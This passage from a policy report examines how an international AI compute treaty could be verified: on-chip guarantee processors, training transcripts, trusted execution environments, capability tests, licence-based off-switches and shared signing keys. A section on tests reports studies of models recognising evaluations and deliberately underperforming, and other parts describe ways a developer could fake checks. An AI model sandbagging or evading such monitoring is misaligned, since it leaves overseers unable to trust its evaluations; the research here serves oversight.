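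Petrie and colleagues have also proposed Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG. A separate "guarantee processor" would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitor every instruction and data transfer. The enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but an attacker who broke into it would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip down.

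According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a FlexHEG device could issue a receipt for each job, showing that the job met some rule without revealing the data or the model. A developer could then produce receipts covering the full capacity of its data centres to prove that it had not exceeded a compute threshold. Someone who used AI chips only for physics simulations could combine a month's receipts into one statement that the chips had done no AI work.

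To apply a limit on training runs, the verifier has to know what the operations were for and which chips worked together, as well as how many operations were performed. At 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, an H100 performs about 2.5 × 10²² operations a year, so 40 of them reach 10²⁴ in a year whether they are used to answer customers' questions or to train one model. The guarantee processor could record what the operations were for and which chips worked together because it has access to the data that passes between chips.

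In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version of FlexHEG could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari cited an assessment that found no working prototype of on-chip metering mechanisms.

### Recomputing parts of a run

A developer can also let a verifier repeat some of the training. Yonadav Shavit proposed this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model built by DeepMind. The developer keeps a *training transcript*, a record of the data, the settings and the weights at many points during the run. The check works as follows:

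1. The developer gives the verifier hashes of the training data, the code and the starting weights.
2. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and sends the verifier a hash of each saved copy, or checkpoint.
3. When the run is over, the verifier picks some segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints.
4. The developer hands over the data and the opening checkpoint for each chosen segment. The verifier confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the training and compares the result with the closing checkpoint.

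When the developer sends the hashes, it does not know which segments the verifier will check, so it cannot prepare only those. Shavit also proposes that chips occasionally record a trace of the weights in their memory. Inspectors could then pick a chip, read the trace and ask which declared run it came from.

Checking a training run by repeating parts of it takes a modest amount of computing and storage. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.2 million chip-hours on H100s. If the developer divided the run into 1,000 segments, repeating 30 of them would take about 95,000 chip-hours, or 3% of the original. Each checkpoint would take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, including the extra values needed to resume training, so all of them would fill about 1.4 petabytes, which a company that can afford the run could also afford to store.

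A verifier that repeated 30 segments would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false segment if a tenth of the transcript were false. If only 1% were false, the chance would be 26%, and the verifier would need to repeat about 260 segments to have a 95% chance. A developer that hid a large amount of training inside a transcript would therefore probably be caught, but one that altered a few important steps might not be.

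The repeated segment will rarely match the original exactly. Chips round their results, and thousands of chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Two honest runs can therefore end with slightly different weights and unrelated hashes, so the verifier must compare the final weights numerically and allow a small difference, which a dishonest developer could exploit.

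Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also warn that a developer may be able to fake checkpoints that survive recomputation without carrying out the declared training. Further tests can make this harder. One uses a finding by Choi and colleagues (2023) that a model tends to do better for a while on data it has just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the data in the transcript, it may not have been trained on that data.

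A recent prototype uses similar ideas to let a company check fine-tuning it has paid a supplier to do. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes the prototype, AFTUNE, which divides the model's layers into blocks, records the values that pass between them and commits to hashes of those values. The customer later chooses which blocks and training steps to check, and a protected part of a chip repeats only those, so most of the training can run at normal speed on ordinary chips. Fine-tuning is much smaller than frontier training, so the prototype does not show whether the method would work at full scale.

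An accurate transcript shows how the developer trained one model but not that it trained no others. To check for others, the verifier needs compute accounting, the ledger of chip-hours, for the whole data centre. It can also check the data that enters and leaves. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that would hash all traffic through a data centre's external connections, described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The verifier would receive only the hashes, but it could later choose some and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check whether a declared job could have produced it. They calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that had misreported 0.1% of its records.

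The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the network, but it would not stop the training run itself. Somebody would still have to make sure nobody carried the model out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, though they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

### Checking secret material

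Weights and training data are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The United States and China would not hand theirs to each other's inspectors, so the recomputation has to happen where neither side can copy the other's.

One option is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected part of a computer whose contents even the owner is not supposed to be able to read. The confidential computing feature on recent chips provides one. A verifier can use a TEE to test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. Both sides approve a program in advance and encrypt their material. The chip receives the keys only after it uses attestation to prove that it has loaded the approved program. It then runs the test and signs the result. The program may release only a pass or a fail, so neither side learns much else. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's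 AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

Leading models are too big for one chip, so the data also needs protection as it moves between chips. Nvidia's Hopper generation can run eight chips in a protected mode, but does not encrypt the links between them. Blackwell chips can encrypt those links. This encryption, together with Nvidia's work on attestation for whole racks, may soon make it possible to test models that fit in a rack. Frontier training fills hundreds of racks, and protecting it would also require securing the network between racks, the storage, and the ordinary processors that manage the AI chips.

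These protections have a poor record against skilled attackers. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology that became known in 2024. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University described an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted signing keys by tapping a computer's memory connections with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a data centre operator has. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

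Governments could avoid relying on the developer's chips by building a separate data centre for verification. Baker and colleagues describe how two governments that distrust each other might share control of it. The verifier would supply, secure and operate the machines, so it could trust that the developer had not altered the test. The developer's side would control the surrounding rooms and everything that went in or out. It could block radio signals, search departing staff for storage devices and limit how much information came out. The verifier would have to defeat these controls to steal the model's weights.

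In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues would combine such a data centre with simple verification devices installed in ordinary data centres. They think serious effort could make this work within a few years, even if developers learned to train large models across many small sites. The shared data centre could be fairly small, since 1,000 H100s could repeat the 30 segments in the earlier example in about four days.

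The two sides might find it harder to agree on the chips. Chinese officials may suspect that an American chip has a hidden way to copy data, and American officials may suspect the same of a Huawei chip. The verifier could have the developer convert its code to run on different hardware, but the results would match less closely. It could also use trusted chips to imitate the suspect ones, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues warned that this would be practical only for very small tests, because it raises the cost by a factor of about 10,000.

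### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Before testing what a model can do, a verifier must make sure it has the right model, because a developer could otherwise submit a weak model and release a stronger one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and checking that the weights and code are the same in testing as in training or deployment. The TEE would sign the hash of the weights together with the test result. Each server offering the model to the public would later attest to the hash of the weights it had loaded, and the two hashes should match.

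But developers often compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run, and they correct faults with further training. Both change the hash, which doesn't show how the model's abilities have changed. A compressed model may be almost identical in ability to the original, while a short period of fine-tuning could add a new skill. An agreement would have to specify which changes require a new test. The verifier should also record the software around the model, since access to a web browser or a better system for storing notes can make the same weights more capable.

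If the servers have no reliable attestation, the verifier can check the answers. It takes a sample of requests, runs them on the tested weights with the same random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) and compares the words with those the server produced. *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can work despite differences in rounding. After 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) used a similar comparison to look for stolen weights hidden inside ordinary answers. Their method slowed such a theft by a factor of more than 200 for a 30-billion-parameter model.

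These methods check only the requests that the verifier knows about. A developer could serve the approved model to the public and use a more capable one inside the company. To detect this, the verifier would have to account for all the developer's compute, not just the compute used for its public service.

### How a score depends on the test

A compute limit can be a single number, but a capability limit must also describe the test. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle-like environments that people can solve without training. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles to the model and passes back its moves. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. A treaty banning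 models that score above 80% would have covered GPT-6 Astra only if the test used the second harness.

The standard harness is better for comparing models, because every model is tested with the same software. But a verifier who wants to know what people could do with a model has to consider the best harness they might use. Somebody could write a better harness after the test, and the model would then exceed the limit without any change to its weights.

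METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR changed a statistical assumption in March 2026, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. A model measured at 12 hours could therefore have dropped below a 10-hour limit without becoming less capable.

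The tasks also have to be hard enough. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and in June it did not consider its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust. When a model solves nearly every task, a test can show that it has reached a certain level but not how far it exceeds it. Before setting a 40-hour limit, governments would need much longer tasks, and METR would have to time people attempting them.

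An agreement would have to specify the test tasks, the harness, the number of attempts, the computing budget for each attempt and the statistical method. It would also need a way to replace the tasks, because developers could train models on any that became public. If the United States and China used different procedures, both could report honest results and still disagree about whether a model was legal.

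### Tests that a model recognises

A capability test is less informative if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which leading models were asked whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have become more capable since then. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, the model said in about 13% of transcripts that it might be in a test.

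A model that recognises a test may still perform normally, but it might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in December 2024 that some models answered fewer arithmetic questions correctly after reading that a high score would lead their developers to remove the skill. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed that developers can also train a model to sandbag. Their models did poorly on questions about dangerous knowledge but kept their scores on ordinary questions. Both experiments used artificial situations, so they show that sandbagging is possible but not how common it is. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging as an open challenge in evaluating models.

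Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. Suppose a limit forbids models that can break into a certain kind of computer network. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of such a network, the verifier only has to rule out help or a leaked solution to conclude that it has the ability. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have had a poor harness or too few attempts, or it may have underperformed deliberately.

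Even if a model fails all of n independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 100 failures, the rate could still be 3%, and an attacker who tried 100 times at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts, which may be impractical if each takes several hours. This calculation also assumes that the model is not deliberately underperforming.

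Evaluators respond by trying harder to draw out what a model can do, which they call elicitation. They can give it better tools and more attempts, undo the training or remove the filters that make it refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tune it on examples of the task. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning on models they had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability without the password. It may work less well on a model that resists it or on a task that nobody can demonstrate. It also requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, which evaluators embedded in a company are more likely to get than outsiders.

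Evaluators can also leave a *safety margin* by acting before the measured ability reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023, since rewritten) called for new tests each time effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. It aimed for a sixfold margin, so that stricter precautions would apply well before a model became dangerous.

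A treaty could use the same approach. If governments considered a 40-hour time horizon dangerous, they might stop development when a model measured 20 hours. If horizons doubled every six months, this would give them about six months to investigate, unless better elicitation showed that the model had already reached 40 hours. The margin would also stop some safe models. A developer whose model measured 21 hours would have a strong reason to dispute the harness or the statistics, so governments should agree on both before they see the score.

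## What hardware checks and software checks can each prove

Hardware checks establish how many chips a developer has, where they are and whether they match the registry. Software checks establish what the chips ran and what the resulting model can do. A sensor clamped to a power cable counts as a software check here because it is used to work out what the chip is running.

| | Hardware checks | Software checks |
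|---|---|---|
| What the verifier counts | Chips, memory stacks, buildings, electricity supply | Operations, training steps, hashes of data and weights, test results |
| Can someone copy it? | Only with a chip factory | Yes, within hours |
| Can a government recall it? | Yes, if it can find the chips and seize them or switch them off | No, once a copy may have left the developer's control |
| Access the verifier needs | Sales records, satellite images, visits to the building | Logs, code, training data and weights, or sensors on the machines |
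| Secrets at risk | Where a country's computing capacity is, how large it is and how fast it could grow | Training methods, customers' work, the weights themselves |
| What a false pass looks like | Every declared chip is present, but some are running a forbidden job, or there are more chips elsewhere | The records match the declared run, but the developer did another run on undeclared chips, or the model hid an ability |
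| What a false alarm looks like | An honest owner scrapped some chips and has no certificate | Two honest runs differ because of rounding, or a climate simulation resembles training |

The biggest practical difference between hardware and software is that software is easy to copy. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which can be sent in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. Ordinary training also leaves copies of the weights on many machines. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to another government, so Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He would rather stop a dangerous model from being trained at all. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so once it exists, inspectors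 would have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

Weapons inspectors have often had a physical signal to measure. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes how inspectors used neutron emissions to enforce the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although both had the same first stage. A model's weights give off no such signal. A military system could correctly log every confirmation from an allied command while the model inside it ignored them all. This is a strong objection to relying on records to show how a model will behave, but a weaker one to limits on training, because training occupies chips and draws power for weeks.

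### Why neither is enough alone

Suppose inspectors count 10,000 H100s in a declared data centre and find that every serial number is in the registry. Those chips can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month at 16-bit precision and half their peak speed. The count would be the same whether they had spent the month answering customers' questions, sitting idle, or training a model with more than 12 times the compute that the MIRI draft permits.

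To find out which it was, the inspectors need software evidence. The operator gives them a training transcript for a permitted run and a ledger of the remaining chip-hours, and the inspectors recompute enough of both to believe them. They now know what these 10,000 chips did, but the transcript doesn't cover machines that took no part in the run. If the developer has another 1,000 H100s in a warehouse, it can reach 10²⁴ FLOP there in 23 days while every record from the declared data centre remains accurate.

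The inspectors therefore need the chip count to know how many chip-hours the ledger must account for, and they need the ledger to check whether the chips were used for anything forbidden. Even together, the count and the ledger do not reveal the hidden warehouse. To find it, a regime also needs factory records that show how many chips exist, and a search for undeclared sites.

Hardware evidence can show how a chip was used in only one case, when the chip was off. Under the MIRI draft, if the available methods cannot give enough assurance about a cluster, the operator must power it down, and inspectors or another approved method must confirm that it stays off. This would be convincing, but it would also stop the chips from running permitted models.

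The two kinds of check can also fail together. A chip may use the same private key to answer a location check and to attest to its software. An operator that extracted the key could fake both results, and the verifier might mistake them for independent confirmation. An agreement should therefore include some checks that do not rely on the chip's key, such as a physical count of the chips and a power sensor that the verifier controls.

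### The MIRI draft's numbers

Inspectors do not have to account for everything. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) describes the IAEA's core purpose as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. The MIRI draft in effect treats anything above its unmonitored allowance of 16 H100-equivalents (two ordinary eight-chip H100 servers) as a significant quantity.

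The draft's training thresholds, approval above 10²² FLOP and a ban above 10²⁴, apply to these small clusters too. The draft rates an H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so if 16 of them work at half that speed,

time to reach a threshold = threshold ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5)

For 10²² FLOP this gives 1.26 million seconds, or 14.6 days. The higher threshold takes 100 times as long, or 1,463 days (about four years).

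Scher and colleagues give times of 7.3 days and two years, half those above, because they assume 8-bit precision, at which an H100 is twice as fast. Their draft counts either the actual operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so using 8-bit numbers doesn't lower a developer's count. Governments should plan around the shorter times, since a violator would probably use 8-bit precision.

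| 16 H100s at 50% utilisation | 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP (banned above this) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 14.6 days | 4.8 months | 4.0 years |
| 8-bit | 7.3 days | 2.4 months | 2.0 years |

Chip monitoring would do little to enforce the approval rule on small clusters. Someone with two servers could pass 10²² FLOP in a week or two, and ten times that amount within five months, without owning enough chips to prompt an inspection. Scher and colleagues accept that undeclared chips could reach the lower threshold, and they consider models trained at about 10²² FLOP harmless with current algorithms. But they also want to use approved runs to learn how quickly algorithms are improving, and they would have no data from runs that avoided approval.

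The ban is better protected, mainly because a violator with 16 chips would take so long to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But 25 such clusters working together would have 400 H100s, worth about $12.5 million at 2025 prices, and could reach it in 59 days at 16-bit precision if they lost no speed by working at separate sites. The draft makes this illegal by treating chips that are networked to work on the same job as one cluster, wherever they are. Somebody would still have to notice that 25 apparently unrelated pairs of servers are exchanging data.

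The draft also limits an unmonitored cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, partly to obstruct training across many small sites. Training a 100-billion-parameter model takes roughly 1,400 gigabytes for its weights and the extra values used in training, so such a cluster could not train one in the usual way. But it could run the top open models, which take up around 1,000 gigabytes. The draft permits this on the grounds that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. If a developer trained a dangerous model of the same size and the weights leaked, any of these small clusters could run it, and the 16-chip allowance would be far too high.

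### Compute as a proxy for capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They call compute "an available proxy", but it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60.

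At the lowest of these rates, the four-year delay would soon disappear. A capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take a third as much next year. With today's methods, 16 H100s could reach it in 16 months. With next year's methods, they would need a little over five months, or 24 days at the highest rate of progress. A violator could therefore finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms. At threefold annual progress, someone who waited 16 months and then trained for 11 months would finish in 27 months, while someone who started today with today's methods would need 48.

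Governments would have to cut the unmonitored allowance from 16 H100s to fewer than two to restore the four-year delay after two years of threefold annual progress. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. Runs that need approval may use only techniques on an approved list, and if inspectors found an unfamiliar technique in the training code, it would be evidence of forbidden research. Interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers would provide more. This might work while only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but it would work much less well if AI systems could do the research themselves.

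Distillation lets a developer pass on abilities that took a lot of compute to create. Pistillo and Villalobos, cited by Ansari, describe a developer that trains a large "teacher" model above a threshold, never releases it, and sells a smaller model that learned from it. A ban on large runs would stop this if inspectors caught the teacher's training. It would do less about teachers that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with open weights that anyone could use to train a small new model. The draft appears to count only the compute used to train the new model, not its teacher's.

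A finished model can also improve its answers by working on a problem for longer. This *inference-time compute* can change what the model is able to do, but it does not count towards a training limit. Barnett points out that a dangerous amount of it might require a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. They would then need to know which model the cluster was running and for what purpose, because a data centre that did no training would pass a check designed to find training.

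Distributed training makes compute harder to count, though it does not change how much capability a given amount of compute can produce. In an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, Ansari treats this as an accounting problem, separate from the effect of better algorithms. He cites research on start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. One of these projects, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its sites only once every 38 minutes, which gives an observer little regular traffic to recognise.

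Ansari also cites the sceptic Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure. He would be right if many small sites could train frontier models as well as one large cluster. The research on distributed training leaves this unclear, and a 10-billion-parameter model is small by current standards. A compute limit would still constrain any developer that needed a large cluster, but governments would have to keep reassessing how large a cluster a dangerous model requires.

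### Ansari's ratings of twenty mechanisms

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale and judged how well each would suit domestic regulation, a bilateral agreement, a multilateral treaty and industry self-regulation. Some mechanisms have more than one rating because a simple version exists but a secure one does not.

| Readiness | Mechanisms | Those at the core of a treaty |
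|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; workload classification with a cooperative provider; power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspection; cutting off cloud customers; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports | Physical inspection |
| Near-term (engineering, but no basic research) | KYC checks; workload classification that resists evasion; location by signal delay; chip registries; attestation with commercial chips; external limits on cluster networks; controls on chip-making equipment | Controls on chip-making equipment |
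| Requires research and development | Operation counters on chips; trusted execution environments for checking jobs; training transcripts; guarantee processors; attestation that resists governments; off-switches in chips; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware | Operation counters; training transcripts; guarantee processors; off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only with several governments' cryptographic approval; network limits built into chips | None, though joint approval would be most useful in a treaty |

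Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. The ratings support this for four of the six core mechanisms. The other two are physical inspection, which could begin now, and restrictions on chip-making equipment, which governments can already impose, although a comprehensive system would take longer. Governments lack a reliable way to replace on-site inspectors with evidence from the chips.

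The ratings are one engineer's reading of published work. Ansari did not survey experts, and notes that intelligence agencies or chip companies may have made more progress in secret. Some ratings may also be too high. For example, Ansari rates workload classification as deployable now partly because of the questionable 95% accuracy figure.

Even if the ratings are right, there may be little time to deploy operation counters. Ansari suggests that chip manufacturing may become too dispersed for governments to impose new hardware, around 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones. If companies started work on the counters at the beginning of 2027, Ansari's estimates for development and deployment imply that the counters would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035, which is too late on the pessimistic assumptions.

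Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about existing hardware. They think engineers could add monitoring devices to it within one or two years if inspectors were already tracking the chips, without waiting for new chips to replace old ones. Until then, they propose giving inspectors continuous physical access. A treaty could therefore start before the technology was ready, if governments were willing to give foreign inspectors that much access.

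### Assurance and secrecy

War on the Rocks argues that governments will find this difficult because each added assurance may expose strategically valuable information. It begins with the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed sending inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two countries also disagreed about other matters, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

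Each government had to choose its number by judging how much cheating it could risk missing and how much spying it could tolerate, not by scientific calculation. Scientists could work out the odds of detection. If seismometers recorded 50 ambiguous events a year and one was a secret test, inspecting three events at random would give a 6% chance of finding it, and inspecting seven would give 14%. Better instruments could also reduce the number of ambiguous events. The MIRI draft's maximum of 20 challenge inspections a year involves the same judgement about missed cheating and spying.

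The article applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might want to know how many chips the developer had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were running. With this information, the monitor could also learn how quickly the developer's country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were and which data centres did national-security work.

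Summaries would reveal less, but a series of them could still show how often a laboratory ran experiments or how reliable its machines were. The other government could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. Better analysis would help it extract secrets as well as catch violations, so the monitored government might offer less data.

*Privacy-preserving verification* is the main technical response. In the scheme proposed by Harack and colleagues, a jointly trusted data centre would check secret material and release only the result. They found this workable even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. They are less hopeful about mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, where detailed regulation would face severe political obstacles.

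How much a check reveals depends partly on how many answers it gives. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information. If 50 data centres each produced one result a month, the results themselves would carry no more than 600 bits a year, about as much as a short sentence. A daily figure for each data centre's computing use would reveal far more, because it would show when large jobs started and stopped. Designers can therefore limit what a check reveals by keeping the answers few and coarse, provided the device has no hidden way to send anything else.

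War on the Rocks says the inspected government must be able to confirm for itself what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. It calls this "filterability" and considers it conjecture whether any system for monitoring frontier compute could achieve it against a state. Ansari goes further, describing perfect privacy and perfect verification as fundamentally in tension. The pass-or-fail example suggests the conflict is milder for a narrow question, such as whether a run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, than for a broad one, such as whether a model is safe.

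Secrets are harder to protect during hardware checks than during software checks. A secure device can compare two hashes without revealing the files, but an inspector who counts the chips in a building learns its location. Barnett expects governments to resist such inspections most at military sites. He suggests that checking satellite images, electricity infrastructure and purchase records could partly replace visits, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite their deep mistrust. Panda interprets the nuclear record as showing that domestic and international politics obstructed strong verification more than technology did.

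To accommodate this resistance, the MIRI draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at facilities that matter to national security. This would make the agreement easier for the American and Chinese armed forces to accept, but it would rely more on the least mature technology at the sites where a government could most easily hide a forbidden run.

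## How enforcers prove their authority and are held to it

An inspector who arrives at a data centre has to prove that a treaty body sent them, and a chip that accepts commands from an enforcer must be able to detect forged ones. The owner of the data centre and its chips also needs protection from genuine enforcers, who might use an inspection to steal secrets or a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute.

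### Licences that run out

An operating licence is a signed permission without which a chip slows down or stops. It avoids much of the problem of forged shutdown orders, because the chip never receives an order to stop. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains that an enforcer has no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. The chip therefore stops by default, and the only message it has to check is a permission to continue. In Petrie's design this works as follows:

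1. The chip generates a random 128-bit number, and its owner passes the number to the enforcer.
2. If the enforcer decides that the owner may go on using the chip, it signs a licence for that number with its private key.
3. The chip checks the signature against the enforcer's public key, which the manufacturer has built into the circuits. It also checks that the licence matches the number it sent.
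4. If both checks succeed, the chip adds a set amount to its usage allowance, which then falls by one with each operation.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts until it receives another licence. Switching the chip off also resets the allowance to zero.

As in attestation, the random number prevents the owner from reusing an old message, in this case last week's licence. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an old one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

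An earlier and simpler version would need only a software update. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence that names one chip, allows a certain number of clock cycles and has a higher serial number than any licence the chip has already used. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, the example licence of 10¹⁵ cycles would last an H100 a little under a week. Owners of chips kept offline could request licences by email and load them from a disk. But the enforcer can issue these licences in advance, so an owner who saved up a year's supply could ignore a ban for a year. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

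Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a gentler form of this "offline licensing" in 2024, in which a chip without a valid licence falls back to 1% of normal performance. This would do less harm to an honest owner whose renewal came late. But 10,000 stolen H100s running at 1% could still do the work of 100, and 100 H100s can reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five months. The fallback would be much safer if the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP.

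Licence length matters for the same reason. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 35 hours, so an operator with a fresh one-week licence could finish four forbidden runs before the chips stopped. The enforcer would have to renew licences daily to prevent even one, and a day's network failure could then stop every honest operator. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

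Like attestation, a licence doesn't identify who is using the chip. If the enforcer found out about the Chinese developer in the running case, it could refuse the operator's next licence, but this would also stop any other tenant on the same chips.

### Off-switches and what exists

If a chip checked its licence in only one place, an attacker could concentrate on that place, for example by disturbing the chip's voltage at the moment of the check. Petrie's later design therefore repeats the check in every one of its scattered security blocks. Each block controls some small but essential operation, such as sending data left or right. Most of a block's 40,000 or so transistors are there to check signatures, yet 10,000 blocks would take up little of an H100:

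10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%

The design work could cost more than the silicon because, as Petrie concedes, the blocks may complicate the chip's layout and a faulty one could prevent legitimate use.

The owner of a secret data centre might worry that a dishonest chip could send encrypted data in place of the random numbers, since the two look exactly alike. Petrie estimates that a chip would send about 10 kilobytes of random numbers at each renewal, but at 16 bytes per number that covers only about 600 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, it would send 160 kilobytes. At that size, 10,000 dishonest chips renewing their licences twice a day could leak a one-terabyte model in about ten months.

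No publicly known AI chip has such an off-switch, and neither of Petrie's papers reports a prototype. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept for the firmware version in three months, because public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary security features. Two years later Ansari still rated hardware-enforced licences and off-switches as needing research and development. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats offline licensing as a future option, for use with less trusted buyers or if the risks from AI come to justify it.

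Companies already sell products with related features. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Intel's On Demand service, which activates features of a server processor after sale. In December 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) pointed to iPhones, which block unauthorised apps, and to Google, which checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards in 2021, but within weeks accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model. The same could happen with firmware licences. If the manufacturer ever signed a faulty version, owners who had not yet installed a later one could keep using it indefinitely.

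A blog post by struct (2024) compares such proposals to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and games. The technology is similar, and people have broken many of those locks. But a pirate has to unlock a film only once to share it with everyone, whereas an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on every chip. Petrie's design is mainly meant to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, and it is less certain to stop a government. A report from CNAS (2024) suggests starting with chips that show when someone has tampered with them, which may be enough if inspectors sometimes visit.

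### Several keys instead of one

Whoever holds the only licensing key can switch off every chip that depends on it. Governments could instead share control through *k-of-n signatures*, in which n parties each hold a key and the chip accepts a licence signed by any k of them.

Suppose that, for each licence, every key has a 5% chance of misuse, meaning that its holder or a thief signs something the agreement forbids. Each key also has a 5% chance of being unavailable when a legitimate licence needs it. If the keys are independent, the chance that at least k of n are misused is

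P = Σ C(n, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

A deadlock occurs when more than n − k keys are unavailable.

| Arrangement | Wrongful approval | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Requiring signatures from both of two governments makes wrongful approval 20 times less likely than requiring only one signature, but nearly doubles the risk of deadlock. If the same risks applied independently to each monthly renewal, requiring both signatures would create a 71% chance of at least one deadlock within a year, compared with 1.4% if any three of five signatures were enough.

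The result for three of five depends heavily on the keys being independent. If three of the holders were close allies who always acted together, they could approve anything by themselves, and the other two could approve nothing without them. Wrongful approval and deadlock would each return to 5%, the same as with one key.

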